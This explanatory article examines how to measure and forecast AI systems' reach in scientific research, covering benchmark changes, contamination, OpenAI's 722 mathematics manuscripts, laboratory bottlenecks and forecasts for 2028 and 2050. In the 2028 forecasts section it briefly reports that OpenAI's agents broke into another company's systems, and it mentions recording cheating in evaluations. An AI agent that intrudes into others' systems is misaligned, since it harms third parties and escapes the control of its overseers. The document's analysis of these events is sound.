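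The FrontierMath corrections had little effect on the trend, but changing the questions can have a much larger one. In January 2026, METR expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, which had not themselves changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because older models scored lower and newer ones higher, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new suite better, but comparing GPT-4's old horizon with GPT-5's new one would mix results from two different test suites.

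Changing the harness affects some scores much more than others. METR also switched to different testing software in the same update, and for most of the five models it compared on the old tasks, the effect was small relative to the uncertainty. The effect was much larger on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard harness, while GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in that harness and 99.9% in a richer one. Of the 92-point total gain, 55 points came with the new model and 37 with the new harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the richer harness as inaccessible to rival developers. If so, Astra's 62.7% is the right score to compare with theirs.

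In log-odds, the harness seems more important than the model, accounting for 6.4 units against 3.0, though the 6.4 depends on tiny differences near the maximum score. If Astra had scored 99.5% instead of 99.9%, the harness would account for only 4.8 units. In percentage points, by contrast, a fast-improving field can seem to stall as its scores approach the maximum.

Contamination can make progress look larger than it is. A newer model's training data is more likely to include an old test's questions and answers. If the model could solve half the questions on its own and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the rest, it will score 60%, and the extra ten points will look like real progress. One precaution is to keep adding new questions, as the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench does.

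Safety filters can make a model seem less capable than it is. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* describes GDPx, a test of long tasks in 11 fields by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. Astra came first when the test excluded cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where filters blocked some of the work. Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology, which SemiAnalysis attributes to the model's looser filters. If a company tightens its filters between two releases, its models could appear to get worse at biology even if their ability improved.

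The choice of benchmarks may also exaggerate overall progress. METR suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks where they expect models to improve soon. This is plausible, because a test on which every model scores zero for years is of little use for comparing them. Benchmark tasks are also usually cheap to run and grade, which makes it easier to train models on similar ones. Progress in areas without good benchmarks, such as much of laboratory work, could therefore be slower than in the published trends.

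### Comparing two dates

A scientist who wants to know whether models have become better at some kind of work could proceed as follows:

1. Run the older and newer models on the same questions, with the same harness, tools, time limit and grading. If the older model is no longer available, regrade its saved answers and leave out any questions that have since changed.
2. Include questions written after the newer model's training data ended. A gain that appears only on older questions may come from contamination.
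3. Count the questions on which the models differ. If the newer model gets 18 right that the older one missed, and misses 6 that the older one got right, its net gain is 12. The standard error is √24, or 4.9, so this is unlikely to be luck.
4. Record refusals, timeouts and cheating separately from ordinary wrong answers.
5. Calculate the gain in both points and log-odds. If the two scales disagree about which of two fields improved more, the scores can't settle it.
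6. To compare fields, find the month in which a model first matched a typical specialist in each one, and report the difference in months.
7. Repeat the test at a third date before deciding whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Two dates give only an average speed.

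## Forecasting which research AI systems will be able to do

A forecast should predict a system's *reach*, which is the set of fields and research stages in which it meets a stated reliability with a stated amount of human help. A rising score doesn't show what research a system will be able to do, because research has many stages and people can take over some of them.

To be a forecast, "AI scientists by 2028" would have to specify the field, the stages of research, the success rate and how much help the system gets. On a loose reading, it has already come true, because AI Scientist-v2 wrote a paper that scored above a conference workshop's acceptance threshold. Almost a third of the human-written papers fell below that threshold, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*.

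Under a strict definition, artificial general intelligence could be decades away. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Different wordings of the same definition can shift the answers by another 10 to 15 years. Clearer questions would remove only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

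A forecast about reach is specific enough to be proven wrong. For example, one could forecast that by the end of 2028, a system on sale to the public will find the exact structures of 80% of drug-like molecules from raw NMR data without human help. In 2026, Kimi K2.6 with specialised tools found the exact structures of 21% of the molecules in such a set.

Success rates depend heavily on how much human help is allowed. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of its agents' successes on research tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate on these tasks is therefore more than twice as high when assisted successes are included.

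### A project with three stages

Suppose a project has three stages, and an AI system improves at each by a constant amount in log-odds. The figures are invented.

| Stage | Success now | Gain per half-year | Success after a year | Time to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 3 months |
| Data analysis | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 months |
| Laboratory work | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 3.5 years |

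A forecaster who looked only at averages would start from an average success rate of 0.47, or −0.13 in log-odds. The target of 0.8 is 1.39 in log-odds, which leaves a gap of 1.52. At the average gain of 0.73 per half-year, the forecaster would expect to reach the target in about one year.

After that year, the system would still fail at laboratory work nearly two-thirds of the time. The average would be only 0.71, because planning and data analysis would have little room left to improve. The average would take about 20 months to reach 0.8.

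If the project needs every stage to reach 0.8, the forecast is 3.5 years, the time the slowest stage takes. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the whole project rises from 7% now to 28% after a year and 80% after 3.5 years. By then, nearly all the remaining failures come from the laboratory.

The forecast changes again if people do the laboratory work. The other two stages both reach 0.8 after ten months, so the system reaches its target more than two and a half years earlier, although it is no more capable. This is a smaller achievement, because if each project needs two weeks of a technician's time, one technician can finish only about 25 a year, however many plans the system produces.

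Most of the uncertainty also comes from the slowest stage. If laboratory work improved by 0.3 units per half-year instead of 0.4, it would reach the target after 4.6 years, and if it improved by 0.5, after 2.8 years. If planning improved half as fast as expected, it would reach the target in six months instead of three, and the forecast for the whole project would stay the same. Forecasters would learn most from better tests of the weakest stage, but those tests are often scarce and expensive.

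### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

The largest set of claimed discoveries is in mathematics, where no stage of research needs a laboratory. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant, sorting related papers into 372 groups. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

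OpenAI checked some of the proofs with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had been checked this way. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a formal statement of the problem, but people still have to judge whether that statement matches the original problem and whether the result is important. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel has not endorsed the findings.

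Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports, citing Retraction Watch, that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them. A sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 others. It is unclear who found the error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit. The three withdrawn manuscripts are about 0.4% of the 722 papers, but that figure reflects only errors found within a day.

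Mathematicians disagree about the value of the collection. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, though he thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to number theory, his specialism. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered seven of them relevant, and that only one had been checked in Lean.

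The model's success rate is also hard to work out. Dividing 372 groups by 4,000 problems gives 9%, but OpenAI left out results it considered minor, one group may answer several questions, and some of the proofs may be wrong. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself, because they are so specific. If so, the 9% would be a poor guide to how often it can solve a problem that a mathematician brings to it. Schwartz's 36 manuscripts had a similar limitation, since he had Claude look for problems that suited it.

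The First Proof challenge is smaller but better suited to measuring reach, because experts set its ten research problems and OpenAI published its attempts at all of them, including the failures. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from specialists, the company considered at least five of its proofs likely to be correct. OpenAI had also been confident about another proof, but specialists judged it to be wrong. Researchers gave the model limited help, sometimes asking it to refine or clarify its reasoning. Ten problems are too few to estimate a success rate precisely.

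OpenAI's output has grown much faster than the capacity to check it. In May 2026, one of its models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI sent the proof to outside mathematicians, and nine of them wrote a companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results with Lean proofs, but noze reports that only AI agents had reviewed them. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but did not disclose how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. The 372 groups followed two months later. If each group needed nine reviewers, the number who wrote the May companion paper, checking them all would take more than 3,000 mathematicians,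 or the same few working for many years.

### Disputed credit and a laboratory trial

It can also be unclear how much human work went into a discovery. In September, OpenAI published a solution to one case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. According to Mint, its model spent 88 hours developing the solution and another 17 formalising and verifying it. Infobae reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

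A similar dispute followed in biology. The Economist reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that the company had used Claude to discover a potential successor to the gene-editing technique CRISPR. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, September 2026) reports that a research group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the enzyme system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

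The dispute affects how we should interpret the discovery even if the enzymes work as Anthropic hopes. If Claude found the system without the group's results, it can identify a promising system in nature. If it relied on those results, the achievement may be closer to interpreting other scientists' data, which is useful but much less than the whole discovery. A dated record of what the group told Claude and what Claude proposed would help settle which happened, whereas laboratory tests of the enzymes would show only whether the system works.

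A randomised trial offers better evidence about physical laboratory work, though it tested people using AI rather than AI systems working alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt the tasks of a multi-step biology workflow with either language models or only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of the others.

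That is a difference of about one person, so the main result can't show whether the models helped. The individual tasks are slightly more informative. The group with language models did better on four of the five, including cell culture, where 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling the tasks gave an estimate that success was 1.4 times as likely with language models (range 0.74 to 2.62). These results are consistent with a modest benefit or with none.

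The trial took place in summer 2025, and there seems to be no similar trial of 2026 models yet. Newer models may give better instructions or recognise more mistakes from a photograph. A novice would still need to learn to handle cells without contaminating them, and it is unclear how much faster they would learn this with better advice.

### Reach within AI research

Companies publish more detail about what agents can do at different stages of AI research than they do for any other field, although they mostly check the results themselves. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed without help 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% of those in launching them, and 25% of those in writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates for broader kinds of work between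 August and October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

This is close to a map of reach, since it covers several stages and states the amount of help. But OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give to agents. If they expect an agent to fail at a task, they may do it themselves, which would make the agents look better than they are. Success rates could also rise as researchers learn what to delegate, even if the agents don't change. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges this about the gains since March. Success rates could instead understate the agents' improvement if researchers give better agents harder work.

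Choosing what to investigate is still mostly a human task. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea they named in GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These accounts are recollections, and people may remember their own contributions more easily than an agent's.

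Outside the companies, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that frontier agents scored below 20% on tests of replicating whole papers. Those agents were older than the ones in OpenAI's report. The kind of task may also explain much of the difference in results, because a replication combines many steps that OpenAI counts separately.

### What scientists report about bottlenecks

If AI speeds up the early stages of research, work should pile up at the later ones. The best evidence on this comes from two studies by companies that sell AI tools to scientists. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of over 600 scientists. Scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and spending most of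 that time on more research.

The later stages of research seem to be holding some scientists back. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44% of the 637 respondents said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as experiments and data collection. 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses.

Scientists spend some of the time that AI saves them checking its outputs. Among those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it on checks and 46% more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has just over five left. Codreanu told Hall that checking time varies widely between fields because some results are much harder to check.

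The results may not apply to scientists in general. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users, and the participants estimated their own time savings. The Gemini data show what people asked for but not whether the answers led to good research. Google also has an interest in finding large savings, though it has less reason to exaggerate the bottlenecks.

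In the study, scientists used language models mainly for general analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions and simulations in their own fields. A forecast that covers only language models could therefore miss progress in a field where a specialised model does the hardest part of the research.

OpenAI's November study covers 1,819 scientists who had signed up for free access to its models. UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas* reports that the researchers analysed more than 580,000 messages. Over two-thirds of the scientists used ChatGPT to generate or refine ideas, but more than half of the average user's messages were about reading and writing. In a separate survey of 251 scientists, respondents estimated that they completed research tasks nearly twice as fast with ChatGPT. About 45% said they had to spend time checking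 or correcting its answers.

Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) reports that 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery, and about half thought it could bring some discoveries forward by three to six years. This is weak evidence about the future, because the respondents had applied for free AI access and probably expect more from AI than their colleagues do. An automatic tool sorted the scientists' ChatGPT messages by type, and to protect privacy, nobody read them to check its accuracy. The study has not been peer reviewed.

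Completing tasks twice as fast does not double the pace of research. Suppose AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

If half of a scientist's work becomes twice as fast, projects speed up by a factor of 1.33. Even if that half took no time, the factor would be only 2. Accurate survey answers about individual tasks can therefore lead readers to overestimate how much faster research is moving.

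Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) describes an analysis by scientists in China and the US of more than 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI were more productive and had more impact, but their research collectively covered a narrower range of topics. The analysis compares people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, so some of the productivity gap may have existed before they started using it. Still, the analysis suggests that an increase in papers doesn't necessarily mean that research is covering more topics.

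### Forecasts for 2028

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It describes this as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. By its own measurements, the company has already reached an earlier goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Neither description gives a success rate, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the company has met its goals.

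The target covers one field, in which nearly all experiments run on computers. If the agents' log-odds of success on tasks of four to eight hours kept rising as fast as they did from March to October 2026, the success rate would reach 80% in about September 2027, six months before the deadline. But even an eight-hour task is much shorter than a research project, and the overall rate can rise quickly while progress on the hardest kinds of work is slow. To use the slowest-stage method, a forecaster would need the trend for each kind of task.

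The target also assumes that OpenAI won't stop or slow down. In summer 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. However, restrictions on one model don't necessarily slow the field. In the week after new limits on Astra, other models took up about 85% of the computing that Astra's experiments no longer used.

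The Economist reports a similar prediction from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that developing better AI systems will be fully within AI's abilities by 2028. *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (The Decoder, May 2026) puts his estimate at about a 60% chance that an AI system will build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Reporting only the date leaves out the roughly 40% chance that this takes longer or never happens.

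Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028, according to a paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Exame described the paper in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026).

A simple calculation from METR's time horizons shows how much such a date depends on the assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, which would take another 5.4 doublings. The table shows when the horizon would reach 500 hours if it doubled every four months, the recent pace, or every seven months, roughly the average since 2019. The 80% row uses a slope of 0.6.

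| Required success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | end of 2027 | spring 2029 |
| 80% | late summer 2028 | summer 2030 |

Mid-2028 is well within this range. But the calculation starts from METR's very uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6 and assumes that progress on software tasks with clear scoring rules carries over to research projects, where a scientist may spend weeks deciding whether an approach is worth continuing. The agents that spent six days on NeurIPS questions failed largely at that decision. The horizon also can't be used to forecast performance on a project that includes three months of waiting for mice to age.

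### A forecast for 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expects AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predictions, expects it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considers 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by the experts' median date gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though multiplying group medians may not give the group's actual median forecast.

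The institute's definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date of AGI therefore depends on the last occupation in which AI meets that standard, just as the laboratory work determined when the three-stage project finished. OpenAI could have an automated AI researcher in 2028 and the panel's 2050 forecast for AGI could still be right, if some other profession proved much harder to automate.

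That would require a long delay between the first field and the last, and the panel may be too cautious. The institute has written that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But benchmarks cover some fields much better than others, so quick progress on them is stronger evidence against the panel's benchmark forecasts than against its date for the slowest occupation.

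### Whether automated AI research will fill the weak areas

If AI systems become good at AI research, they could build better models, and those models might improve even in fields where today's models are weak. Extending the slow stage's current trend would then predict too late a date, because progress would speed up. In the three-stage project, if laboratory work began to improve at 1.0 unit per half-year after the first year, it would reach 0.8 after about two years instead of 3.5.

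This argument depends on improvements spreading from one field to others. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, expects them to, citing the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that large, general AI systems have tended to overtake those carefully designed for a single task. The Economist also describes preliminary work, led by Yong Liu at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in which a version of Alibaba's Qwen model trained on questions about protein folding also got better at spatial, scientific and general reasoning.

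The protein result is encouraging, but all those abilities can be tested on a computer, so it doesn't show that training on proteins makes a model better at deciding why an experiment failed. The Economist also mentions that training on scientific problems could instead make models more jagged, because companies concentrate on questions whose answers are easy to verify. OpenAI's mathematics is an extreme example of what such training might produce.

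AI systems could also help weak fields by writing the missing software, as Claude did for BootLoops, or by building simulations that replace some experiments. A simulation still needs data from the real system, however, and Hall reports that such data become harder to obtain as experiments grow more complex.

Critics of the argument reply that in much of science, the slow part is the experiment rather than the model. Cells take days to grow, and researchers running a clinical trial have to wait to see what happens to the patients. James Zou of Stanford, who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automated physical laboratories can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate, and the equipment can be prohibitively expensive. If laboratory work takes 60% of a project's time and AI makes everything else instant,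 the project goes only 1.7 times as fast.

OpenAI expects that as agents take over more of the work in AI research, the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the main bottlenecks, and that limited computing power may hold back experiments. Bottlenecks can occur even in a field without experiments. In mathematics, a model produced proofs faster than Lean and mathematicians could check them.

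The reply is strong where the number of experiments is fixed, but a better model might reduce that number. If it could pick the ten most promising molecules out of a hundred, a laboratory would run a tenth of the tests, each taking as long as before. If laboratory work takes 60% of the project's time, that alone would speed up the project by a factor of 2.2, more than making all the other work instant would.

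How much this helps will depend on how well models can predict results, and the evidence is mixed. Claude has designed proteins that bind their targets as well as proteins designed by human experts, so a laboratory might need to test fewer designs. But GPT-5.4 did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions about whether scientific advances would happen. The number of experiments that laboratories need for each confirmed result would be a useful measure to track in each field. If it falls as models improve, forecasts based on the slowest stage should give earlier dates. If it stays the same while untested hypotheses accumulate, better models will mostly add to the hypotheses waiting to be tested.
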